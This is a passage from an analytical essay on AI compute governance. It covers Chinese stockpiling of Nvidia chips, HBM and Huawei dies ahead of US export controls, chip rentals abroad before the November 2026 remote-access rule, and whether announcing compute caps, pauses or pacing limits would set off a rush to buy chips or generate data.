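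New demand from DeepSeek can explain why companies wanted far more chips, but not why they began preparing in 2024, and it does not fully explain why they wanted a year's supply by May. "A year's supply" presumably means a year at the old rate of use, so if DeepSeek had doubled what companies needed, a million chips would have lasted only six months. Companies would then have needed about $6 billion of chips a quarter, and $6–10 billion of their $12–16 billion in first-quarter orders would have been bought ahead. If DeepSeek had tripled demand, the amount bought ahead would be $3–7 billion. I would not put much weight on any one of these numbers, since nobody has published how many chips the companies needed, but both assumptions imply some stockpiling.

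### Machines, memory and dies

A company can also stockpile what it needs to make chips.

The most important machines are lithography systems, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the most advanced ones. The Netherlands said in March 2023 that it would restrict exports of some lithography systems. Its rule took effect that September, but ASML could still ship many of the affected machines under licence until the end of the year. China imported about $1.1 billion of lithography equipment from the Netherlands in December 2023, roughly ten times as much as in December 2022, according to Chinese customs figures. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, and reached 46% in the third quarter of 2023.

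ASML attributed much of this to a backlog of Chinese orders from earlier years. It had filled them slowly while serving other customers, and when those customers postponed deliveries in 2023, Chinese buyers moved up the queue. Sales in the following year support that account. China's share was 49% in both of the first two quarters of 2024, after the cut-off, when ASML could sell it only older models. If the 2023 sales had mostly been a rush to beat the deadline, they should have dropped afterwards. However, buyers may have feared that the older models would be restricted next, and the Dutch government did start requiring licences for two of them that September. Imports of all chipmaking machines rose only 14% in 2023, so the jump was concentrated in the kind of machine that the new rule covered.

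BIS announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and gave companies until the end of the month to comply, but buyers had been expecting them since at least the summer. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and some smaller companies had been stockpiling HBM from Samsung, and that about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year came from China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had accumulated 13 million stacks of HBM. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese AI chip, uses eight stacks, so this would be enough for about 1.6 million chips.

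Huawei also held a large stock of dies, the pieces of silicon that do an AI chip's calculations. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. McGuire calls this illicit because TSMC had not been allowed to make advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. Another company had placed the orders, and TSMC stopped the shipments in October 2024 after analysts found one of its dies inside a Huawei product. Huawei was evading an existing ban rather than stockpiling before a new one, but it must have known the arrangement could end any day, which gave it the same reason to order more than it could use.

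The table below compares the rounds of stockpiling. Its delivery figures are more reliable than its order figures, because companies report deliveries to investors and customs officers count them, while order figures mostly come from anonymous sources.

| Cut-off | Goods | Reported orders | Delivered in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Huawei's Kirin 9000 from TSMC | 15 million (press reports) | 8.8 million (press reports) |
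| October 2023 | Nvidia A800 and H800 | Over $5 billion for 2024 (*Wall Street Journal*, in Lim) | A small part, at most |
| End of 2023 | Dutch lithography machines | Backlog of unknown size | $1.1 billion in December alone (Chinese customs) |
| End of 2024 | HBM | Unknown | About 13 million stacks (SemiAnalysis) |
| April 2025 | Nvidia H20 | Over $12 billion (Nikkei Asia); at least $16 billion (The Information) | $4.6 billion (Nvidia's accounts) |

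Buyers who already had a supplier with stock to sell did best. Samsung could deliver millions of units of memory, while Nvidia had to make its H20 chips first.

### Renting abroad before the November 2026 rule

Until recently, Chinese companies could legally rent any Nvidia chip, provided it stayed outside China. BIS had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The rules on buying chips abroad were less clear. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries also needed a licence for advanced chips (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026), so renting became the obvious route.

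Some of these rentals were large. In *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, Morales (2026) found one in the filings of Nscale, a British data-centre company preparing to sell shares in the United States. A Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance had rented the chips in Norway and provided 73% of Nscale's 2025 revenue. Hwang Se-woong (2026) reported that DayOne, a Singaporean data-centre operator, got 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters believed to be ByteDance.

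#### When the rule took effect

According to its text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect when the government published it on 19 November 2026. BIS's press release is dated 15 November, and the rule went on public display on the 16th. Press accounts gave conflicting effective dates. For example, Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) listed the rule as taking effect in 90 days.

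Under a separate 90-day deadline, a data centre that was already supplying a lot of computing power to Chinese companies has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or it may "face future export restrictions". Chips that were already on their way had 30 days to arrive, under certain conditions.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a licence is needed when a data centre supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. This is roughly 760 H200s, so ByteDance's chips in Norway would be well over the limit. Linked data centres count as one. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social media companies. Separately, most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for advanced chips, whoever their customers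 are.

#### Did Chinese companies rush?

Chinese firms had at least 12 weeks to stockpile. On 28 August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* relayed a report that the administration was considering a rule to control that access and might show it to trade groups in September.

The best evidence of a rush dates from only a week before the rule. On 12 November, three people told Reuters that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The companies feared that a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's ties to a Singapore data-centre business would push Washington to act. According to the Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a large Chinese cloud company had discussed locking in capacity, some others had contacted data centres about reservations, and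 smaller AI labs were considering it. These were enquiries and internal discussions, and nobody has reported a signed contract or a number of chips.

Rental prices don't show an obvious rush either. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports an index in which the price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's best chips, rose from $4.55 an hour in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026. That is a 70% increase, but the price rose steadily all year, as one would expect if demand for AI was growing everywhere. By 24 November it had fallen to $7.19, and data centres in Asia that had planned to sell to Chinese customers were looking for American ones instead. A 7% fall within weeks suggests that Chinese companies had been renting a good deal before the rule, but it doesn't show whether they had rented more because of it.

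Investment in Southeast Asian data centres was booming. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *Sudden chill amid a boom*). But this includes investment for American customers, and Chinese internet companies had already been building in the region for about two years (Yicai Global, *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*). Most of the money must have been committed before August.

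Any late rush was probably small. According to one Taiwanese newspaper, new B300 orders were taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive in November, so a data centre that ordered chips when the news broke in August would probably not have received them in time. Nvidia was also tightening supply. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that in early November the company told cloud customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China.

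Nobody can stockpile rented computing time the way Huawei stockpiled memory. An H20 in a Shenzhen warehouse still works after a ban, but a three-year rental in Johor signed on 12 November is safe only until February, unless the data centre gets a licence. A data centre that needs no more American chips, however, might keep its Chinese customers and accept the "future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's legal claims about existing arrangements can be contested, so a few of these rentals could last longer than BIS intends.

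SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese companies may move model training back to China and run the models in overseas data centres.

### How much time did the stocks buy?

"Months of supply" can mean two things for a stockpile. For finished chips such as the H20, which aren't used up, it means how many months of purchases the buyers brought forward. For HBM and dies, which manufacturers use up, it means how many months of production the stockpile allowed.

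The rush to buy H20 chips brought forward very few purchases. Chinese companies received $4.6 billion worth in under three months, which would be four to five months of purchases at the average 2024 rate. That gave them about two extra months of supply, or almost none compared with the faster rate of late 2024. If they had received all the chips they ordered, they would have had 12 to 16 months' worth at the 2024 rate. Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, but Beijing then discouraged companies from buying them.

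Huawei's parts lasted much longer. A 910C contains two dies, so three million dies could make up to 1.5 million chips, close to the 1.6 million that Huawei's HBM would allow. McGuire's middle estimate is that Huawei made 400,000 in 2025 and would make another 500,000 in 2026, alongside a newer chip. Those 900,000 chips would need 1.8 million dies. TSMC's dies alone would cover that, leaving over a million for the older single-die 910B, which Huawei was already producing in 2024. Every 910C made up to the end of 2026 could therefore have come from silicon that Huawei got before TSMC stopped supplying it. McGuire similarly suggests that TSMC may have made most or all of the 910Bs and 910Cs, because the chips Huawei planned for 2026 had less processing power than the 910C, which would be odd if Chinese factories had been making the 910C without difficulty.

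Estimates of Huawei's production vary too much to show how much the stockpile helped. The US Commerce Department expected Huawei to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while people familiar with the company's plans expected 300,000–400,000. Sources even disagree about SemiAnalysis's estimate. McGuire cites it as 200,000–300,000 finished chips, with HBM as the bottleneck, but *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) cites it as about 800,000. The lower figure seems inconsistent with a stock of 13 million HBM stacks, but it may describe what Huawei could produce after using them up, when it would depend on Chinese memory. If so, the stockpile let Huawei make around three times as many chips as it otherwise could have, an effect that will end when the memory runs out.

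Lithography machines are the most durable part of the stockpile, because they can print chips for decades if someone maintains them. The Dutch machines let China make more 7-nanometre chips, but its factories haven't yet moved beyond that generation, which Nvidia last used for a chip it released in 2020.

#### How quickly old chips lose value

A stock of chips also loses value as better ones appear, and it does so very fast for the largest training runs. McGuire estimates that the computing power of a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate, a stock just large enough for a frontier run in October 2023 would supply less than a quarter of the computing power needed for one a year later, and about 6% after two years.

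Many uses of AI chips don't require a frontier training run. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. It released V3 in December 2024, 14 months after the United States banned exports of the H800 to China. Phillips-Robins and Tan think that DeepSeek's 2025 models also relied partly on chips it imported before the 2023 controls. Eugene Lee, an engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia in 2025 that many large Chinese models still depended on H100s and H800s that companies had bought earlier.

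Market prices haven't fallen steadily either. Renting an H100 cost around $8 an hour in early 2023 and between $2 and $3 by late 2024, as supply caught up with demand. The B300's rental price then rose 70% in the year to October 2026. A ban creates scarcity, which can push up the price of an ageing chip. A server of B300s was selling for up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's grey market in November 2026, according to Stan. A Chinese company that had stockpiled good chips before a ban could probably have sold them later for more than it paid.

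### Did stockpiling change the balance of compute?

Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the United States had between 9 and 12 times as much AI compute as China in April 2026. They count each country's AI chips and weight them by how effective each type is. The range is wide because they have to guess at Huawei's production, smuggling and how long chips last. If the American total is right, a ratio of 9 implies a third more Chinese compute than a ratio of 12.

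Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2025 that about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify was in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of 5 to 1. Its data covered only a fraction of the world's chips, and owners don't always disclose their clusters, so comparing this ratio with later estimates doesn't show that the American lead doubled in a year.

The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, so the $4.6 billion of H20s, about 380,000 chips, had the processing power of around 60,000 H200s. Nvidia made some 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, most of them more powerful than the H200. This comparison considerably understates how well the H20 runs models, because that depends heavily on memory speed, and the H20's memory is nearly as fast as the H200's. Even so, 380,000 H20s would have been too few to move the ratio outside the existing uncertainty.

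The dies and HBM mattered more than the H20s. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, which has the same processing power as an H200. If Huawei turned all of the TSMC dies into working 910Cs, they would match about 900,000 H100s, or 15 times the computing power bought in the H20 rush. Some dies always fail in assembly, so the real number is lower.

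Smuggling and renting chips may have added at least as much compute as stockpiling. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing over 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. That would be around a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including their share of the server and cooling. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks smuggled and rented chips probably made up almost half of China's AI compute.

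Legal purchases ahead of a deadline seem to have weakened the controls less than purchases that broke or avoided them. The exception is HBM, which Huawei bought legally and needed to make the dies usable. HBM was the scarcest part of the supply chain, Samsung had plenty to sell, and buyers had months of warning. It's hard to find another round of controls where all three were true.

Stockpiling also matters less than which chips Washington allows China to buy. McGuire, who wants the controls to stay, estimates that Huawei's total output in 2025 had under 3% of the computing power of Nvidia's, and that this share would fall to 1% by 2027. Assumptions twice as favourable to Huawei still gave only 5% and 2%. Three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered over two million by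 April, but Beijing had asked them in January to halt their orders, and Bessent said in November that they had ordered few.

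## Would announcing a compute cap or a pause start a race?

Chinese stockpiling before export controls is the nearest thing to a test of this question, but export controls bind only one side. American companies had no reason to hoard H20s in early 2025, because they could buy better chips before and after the ban. A mutual cap would give buyers in both countries a reason to hurry at the same time, and most of them would be ordering from the same suppliers. If Huawei had been stockpiling Samsung's memory before a mutual cap, American buyers would probably have wanted it too.

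The US government would also behave differently before a mutual cap than it did in October 2023, when it wanted to stop chip sales to China and cut the notice period short. Nvidia gains from a rush whoever is buying, but the government would still want to restrict Chinese purchases. It might, however, welcome American companies buying as many chips as possible before inspectors counted them. The result could resemble the unequal version of the worked example, in which only one rival can build freely.

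### What companies could bring forward

How much companies could do before a cap or pause depends on how much notice they get. A domestic pause like the one the AI Futures Project describes might leave them only days or weeks, while a treaty would give them much longer. An American moratorium could also accidentally give them a long window. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* predicts an immediate court challenge, and companies might not know for months whether the moratorium would bind them.

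| | Within 3 months | Within 12 months | Within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Other buyers' places in the queue; old chips that owners would have scrapped | Some extra output, if suppliers switch capacity from other products | Output from new production lines, if suppliers expect demand to last |
| Data centres | Nearly finished buildings | Sites already under construction | New sites that already have a power supply |
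| Large training run | A run on chips the company already has | A run on a cluster due that year | Several runs, on successive clusters |
| Stored synthetic data | As much as existing chips can generate | More, from better models | More again |
| Research results | Experiments already planned | A year's research programme | Two years' research, including work on new types of chip |

A wafer of advanced processors spends three to four months in the factory, and the chips must then be packaged, tested and assembled into servers. Judging by the recent wait for Nvidia's B300, a company that placed its first order on the day a cap or pause was announced would probably receive nothing for half a year, unless it bought another customer's earlier place in the queue.

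The queue is long because several parts of the supply chain have shortages at once. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging, which mounts a processor and its HBM on a single base, and has struggled since 2023 to expand it fast enough. Only three companies make HBM in large quantities, and two of them, SK Hynix and Micron, had sold their entire 2026 output before the year began. Electrical equipment takes even longer. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that large transformers could take up to four years to arrive, and manufacturers of big gas turbines had filled most of their production slots for several years ahead.

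A company can build a data centre quickly if it finds a shortcut. In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused Memphis factory in 122 days, using mobile gas turbines for part of the power. Most large sites take a year or two, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the wait grows significantly with each tenfold increase in scale. A company could therefore rush a data centre of a familiar size more easily than a record-sized one.

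A training run needs much less notice if the company already has the chips. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and perhaps a third of that in practice, so 100,000 of them would reach the 10²⁴-operation ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in a little over eight hours. With three months' notice, the company could use the same chips to finish a run more than 250 times as large.

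Synthetic data, meaning text and worked solutions that AI models generate for training other models, is even easier to stockpile. The AI Futures Project names this as one of the biggest weaknesses of a pause that makes companies spend all their compute on outside customers. Before the pause, a company could use its best model to generate training data and save it for when training resumed. Counting chips would not reveal this. If the pause stopped everyone, the data would keep much of its value, because no rival could train a better model to produce better data.

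A company could do something similar with research by running the experiments that need many chips before the pause and having its staff analyse the results during it. The AI Futures Project also expects people to keep finding ways to run existing models with less compute during a pause, which would let a company do more with the same chips by the end.

A company could do only a limited amount of extra research before a freeze. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers, and leaves another 7% idle. If this company stopped serving customers and used all its idle chips, its research compute would rise by only about 40%, and it would lose its revenue. It could much more easily use the 64% to generate data that it could store, instead of running experiments whose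 results might soon be out of date.

### Would an announcement produce more chips?

If the leading firms already buy every chip they can get, announcing a cap would change who gets chips more than how many are made. There is good evidence that they do. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft still cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because capacity it had ordered from other companies was late, so it evidently had money it couldn't spend in time.

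Their customers are waiting too. Amazon's cloud division says it has sold out into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026) reports that customers are queuing for computing power and that order books run to 2028.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that factories will make 100 chips before the reference date, and that American buyers expect to get 70, Chinese buyers 5 and everyone else 25. If the Americans raise their bids and take 80, everyone else gets 15 and the total is still 100. The rush has succeeded for the American buyers, whose allowance under the freeze is ten chips larger, and companies at the frontier now hold more of the world's compute. Prices have also risen, so the buildup would look large if measured by spending, even though factories made no extra chips.

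Output isn't completely fixed, however. Memory makers can switch production lines from ordinary memory to HBM, and TSMC can give AI chips some of the capacity it now uses for phones. These changes take months, so they matter more in a twelve-month window than in a three-month one. If inspectors were going to count chips without regard to quality, Chinese factories could also make more 7-nanometre chips, which few people would choose today.

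A freeze would also give companies a reason to buy chips they cannot yet use. In November 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company had chips in stock that it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with enough power. A company in that position would normally postpone new orders, but not if its aim was to have the chips on site when inspectors arrived. Companies would also stop scrapping old chips, which would raise their count without any new production.

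Money is another limit on a rush. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports a London research firm's projection of a $600 billion gap as the big cloud companies commit more to data centres. Meta is selling $35 billion of stock. A company in this position would struggle to pay for a large rush even if chips were available. A government could pay, and might well do so if it regarded its baseline as a matter of national security.

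If the window before a freeze is long, ordinary growth could matter more than any rush to buy chips. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports forecasts from TrendForce, a research firm, for nine large American and Chinese cloud companies. TrendForce expects their capital spending to rise 106% to $957 billion in 2026, which implies about $465 billion in 2025, and to exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027. These companies would therefore spend more in 2027 than in the two previous years together. A freeze announced now, with a reference date at the end of 2027, would let them roughly double their recent investment even if no one bought chips early.

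### Which limits invite a rush?

The answer differs a good deal between the limits that people have proposed for AI.

| Limit | What a company would hurry to do | Notice it would need | What it would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on chips held | Buy chips, including poor ones, and keep old ones | None for old chips, six months or more for new ones | A larger allowance for as long as the freeze lasts |
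| Ceiling on training runs | Finish a large run | Days to months | A model that rivals could not legally match |
| Minimum share of compute for customers | Generate data and run experiments | Weeks | A store of data and results |
| Waiting period between models | Finish a model before the rule starts | Weeks to months | Earlier use of one model |
| Fixed capability level | Catch up, if it is behind | Months or more | Little that it could not get later |
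| Capability of today's best model | Train a better model before the measurement | Months | A higher limit |

A freeze on chips held is the only one of these that turns hardware directly into an allowance, so it should produce the strongest demand for chips. It also involves the longest lead times, which would partly offset that demand in a short window but not in a two-year one, because suppliers would have time to respond.

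A ceiling on the size of training runs has nearly the opposite effect on hardware. It makes a very large cluster less useful after the cut-off, so a company that expected a ceiling would have little reason to order more chips for training. It would instead want to use its existing chips for large runs before the cut-off. A model finished by then could become very valuable, unless the rule also covered models trained before it took effect. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, warn that a developer could get round the ceiling by dividing a large run into many smaller ones that each stay under the limit. They also expect better algorithms to make any fixed ceiling obsolete, and propose that experts revise it regularly. A developer that expected the ceiling to fall would have reason to hurry again before each revision.

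A minimum share for outside customers doesn't reward a company for holding more chips on a particular date, and it makes each new chip less useful for research. Under a rule that limited research on capabilities to 15% of compute, Dean and Larsen's example company would need more than four times as many chips to do as much of that research as before. But the rule does give companies a reason to rush to produce data before it takes effect. In the three months before the limit, the company would spend 64% of its compute on research. That is about 16% of a full year's compute, slightly more than the 15% it would be allowed for the whole first year. If it could turn most of those three months' work into stored data, it would start with roughly an extra year's allowance. The real advantage would be smaller, because much of the stored data would be less useful than research the company could adjust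 as it went along.

This affects how much delay such a rule could produce. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress once AI does most AI research, by about a year. The paper's rules count data generation as capabilities research, so a company could not generate data freely once the limit applied, but data it had generated earlier would not count.

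Limits on research, unlike a freeze on holdings, also give companies a reason to hide chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could evade almost any such limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Auditors would need a reliable list of chips at the start, so a company planning to cheat would want to acquire its unlisted chips during the announcement window, probably in small lots.

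A waiting period gives companies the least to gain from rushing. Under the 60-to-90-day wait that Dario Amodei has proposed, a developer that finished a model just before the rule took effect would save at most three months on that model, and its next model would have to wait. Some designs could even make rushing useful. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), the clock starts when a developer gives an auditor a short code that identifies the exact version of the model. Developers could get ahead by submitting versions early, which would also let safety testing start earlier. The proposal deliberately lets training continue during the wait. If training had to stop too, developers would submit fewer versions for testing, and algorithmic improvements would pile up until the wait ended.

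A shorter rush comes with a smaller delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a 60–90 day waiting period starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, on the generous assumption that it applies to every small improvement. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates limits on research compute as similar to waiting periods or slightly better, and favors using both. The compute limit slows research immediately, while the waiting period has more effect later.

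The incentive to race depends most on wording when the limit is on capability. If governments fix the level in advance, developers can't raise it by buying more chips. Developers below that level would have good reason to reach it, but they already have that reason without a limit. If the limit is instead the best performance anyone has achieved by a certain date, whoever trains the best model before then sets it, and a developer close to finishing a better model would want to hurry.

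OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recently suggested that developers agree on common limits until people are better able to understand and monitor AI. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They think it would help, though less than other proposals, and note that developers could game it, for example by building a very capable model that never used the letter Z and so scored badly on ordinary text. The limit would leave no time for a rush if it started immediately, but plenty if companies spent six months negotiating it.

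An older idea sets no date for a pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines how developers could pause together if one of them turned out to have a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Nobody knows in advance when that will happen, so developers can't time a rush to beat it. They would instead be tempted to test less thoroughly or report their findings late.

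### What people have argued about pauses

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its critics mainly worried that chips would keep improving during a pause and that companies could use all the added computing power at once when it ended. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. AI might then improve too suddenly for anyone to correct mistakes. People call this buildup of unused computing power a hardware overhang.

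The critics also expected countries outside a pause to take the opportunity to invest more, and companies inside it to look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. They doubted that all the important countries would join. These arguments concern what happens during and after a pause, but chips that companies buy beforehand would add to the same overhang. The growth in the 2023 arithmetic now looks slow, because spending has grown much faster than chips have improved. The nine companies in TrendForce's forecast were on course to double their spending in 2026.

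The most useful reply is AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if governments suddenly lift it or companies evade it, and developers can then largely catch up to where they would have been. A government could therefore reduce the overhang by raising the limit gradually. The critics of 2023 thought a real government was unlikely to do this carefully. Others predicted that officials would foresee the rapid progress and never dare to lift the pause.

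Whether a company stockpiles should depend heavily on which of these predictions it believes. If it expects the pause to end suddenly, stored chips and data will be extremely valuable when that happens. If it expects the pause to last indefinitely, the chips are useful only for serving customers and the data may never be useful. The belief about overhang that makes people oppose a pause would therefore also encourage companies to prepare for the end of one.

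Some supporters of a slowdown now accept part of the criticism. The AI Futures Project describes compute that an international agreement keeps out of capabilities work as "dry tinder", since it could allow very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. It proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side could destroy the other's chips. It worries less about this risk under domestic limits, which it expects to be shorter.

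Others prefer a slowdown that never stops completely. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later in a worse position, but is more sympathetic to adjusting its speed. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) argues that nobody can time a pause precisely, and recommends limits that rise over time or taxes with a variable rate. The essay's main plan combines a hard cap on each developer's research compute with a tax that gets steeper as the developer approaches the cap. Announcing a tax also creates a problem, because companies can do more research before it starts, just as shoppers buy more before a sales tax goes up.

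The sharpest disagreement is about whether to stop before negotiating. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project want to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then push hard for an international deal. This would leave American companies little time to rush their research, but they could still buy chips during the talks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

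Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack expects this advantage to matter more as AI improves, because compute will increasingly do the work of researchers and other employees. A Chinese official who accepted this argument would have good reason to build more chip factories before agreeing to any limit that preserved the ratio.

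Governments can do more to stop a rush in AI than they could in many earlier cases. As *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) notes, frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a specific supply chain, which gives anyone trying to restrain it considerable leverage. A few governments could tell TSMC and the memory makers not to fill unusual orders, but they have no comparable way to stop a company from generating data on chips it already owns.

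### Did the 2026 proposals change what companies did?

There is no public evidence that any company raised its spending or brought forward a model because of the calls for pacing in 2026. The clearest figures are the spending forecasts that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft give their investors. Fitzgerald's totals of these forecasts for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July. The July figures came out at about the same time as the employees' letter, so the letter can't have caused the increase. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI models. The October total was almost unchanged from July, at $720–740 billion.

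The companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves at most about $225 billion for the last three months. That would be close to the third quarter's figure, so there is no sign of a late surge. TrendForce raised its forecast of spending growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%, but demand for AI was already growing quickly, and there is no evidence that the proposals caused the change.

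The one company known to have changed its plans, Anthropic, slowed down. It adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. Research at Anthropic continues during the delay. The 14-day wait would put off full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up.

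These observations are a weak test of how companies would react to a real cap. Nobody has proposed a chip freeze, with a reference date, that companies expect a government to adopt, and the American president has said that he opposes strong regulation. In the worked example, even a 10% chance of a freeze raised purchases only modestly. If companies put the chance at 1 or 2%, their response would be too small to detect in a market that doubled in a year. Some of the easiest preparations, such as storing data, wouldn't appear in public figures either.

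### Could an expected cap deter investors instead?

An announcement could also reduce building, because the companies increasingly depend on outside investors and data centres take years to pay for themselves. Epoch AI expects investors to increase spending in steps, checking what the resulting products earn before putting in more. A credible cap would give them a reason to stop at the next step, perhaps well before the cap took effect.

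Investors' response would depend on what the cap left companies free to sell. A freeze on chips would make existing chips scarcer and possibly more profitable, so investors might pay for a rush now and expect little growth later. A limit on research would leave companies free to serve customers, who are already queuing. In Dean and Larsen's example, cutting capabilities research to about a fifth of compute raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%. Prices would probably fall, but revenue might well rise. A treaty that stopped new models for decades would be much worse for investors, since current spending makes sense only if they expect AI to earn far more than it does now.

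Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading after it announced its wait and delay, Parekh reports, citing Reuters. Investors evidently didn't see a modest voluntary slowdown as a disaster. We can't infer much more from one morning's trading, particularly since the shares had fallen the week before.

Suppliers would have more to lose from a freeze than buyers. TSMC and the memory makers recover the cost of a new production line over many years, and after the reference date they could sell AI chips only as replacements for old ones. If they believed the freeze would happen, they would be reluctant to build lines for a temporary rush. This is another reason to expect higher prices and a scramble for existing output, even with two years' notice. China might be an exception, because its government already pays for chip factories that private investors would consider unprofitable, and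 it could keep doing so regardless of forecast demand.

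## Is the lead in AI chips a bargaining chip for an agreement?

China's chip factories also matter to one argument about how to reach an agreement. Some Americans think the United States should keep or widen its lead in AI chips before it negotiates. They argue that China will accept a limit on both countries only if it otherwise expects to lose the race. In economists' terms, this would improve the United States' threat point, the outcome it can expect without a deal, and worsen China's.

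### Do they want a deal or a lead?

One of the clearest statements of this argument is a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum comment by someone who works on export-control policy. The commenter was replying to alesziegler, a pseudonymous writer who had defended Trump's decision to let China buy better chips. The commenter argued that if Washington equalised access to compute before an agreement, China would be well placed to race and would have no reason to pause. Countries disarm as part of a treaty, the commenter added, not before one. The commenter also thought lifting the controls wouldn't win back much trust, because imposing them had already done the diplomatic damage.

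In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib expect China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Their tone has hardened since 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 alarmed Washington and their *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* called international collaboration the rational response.

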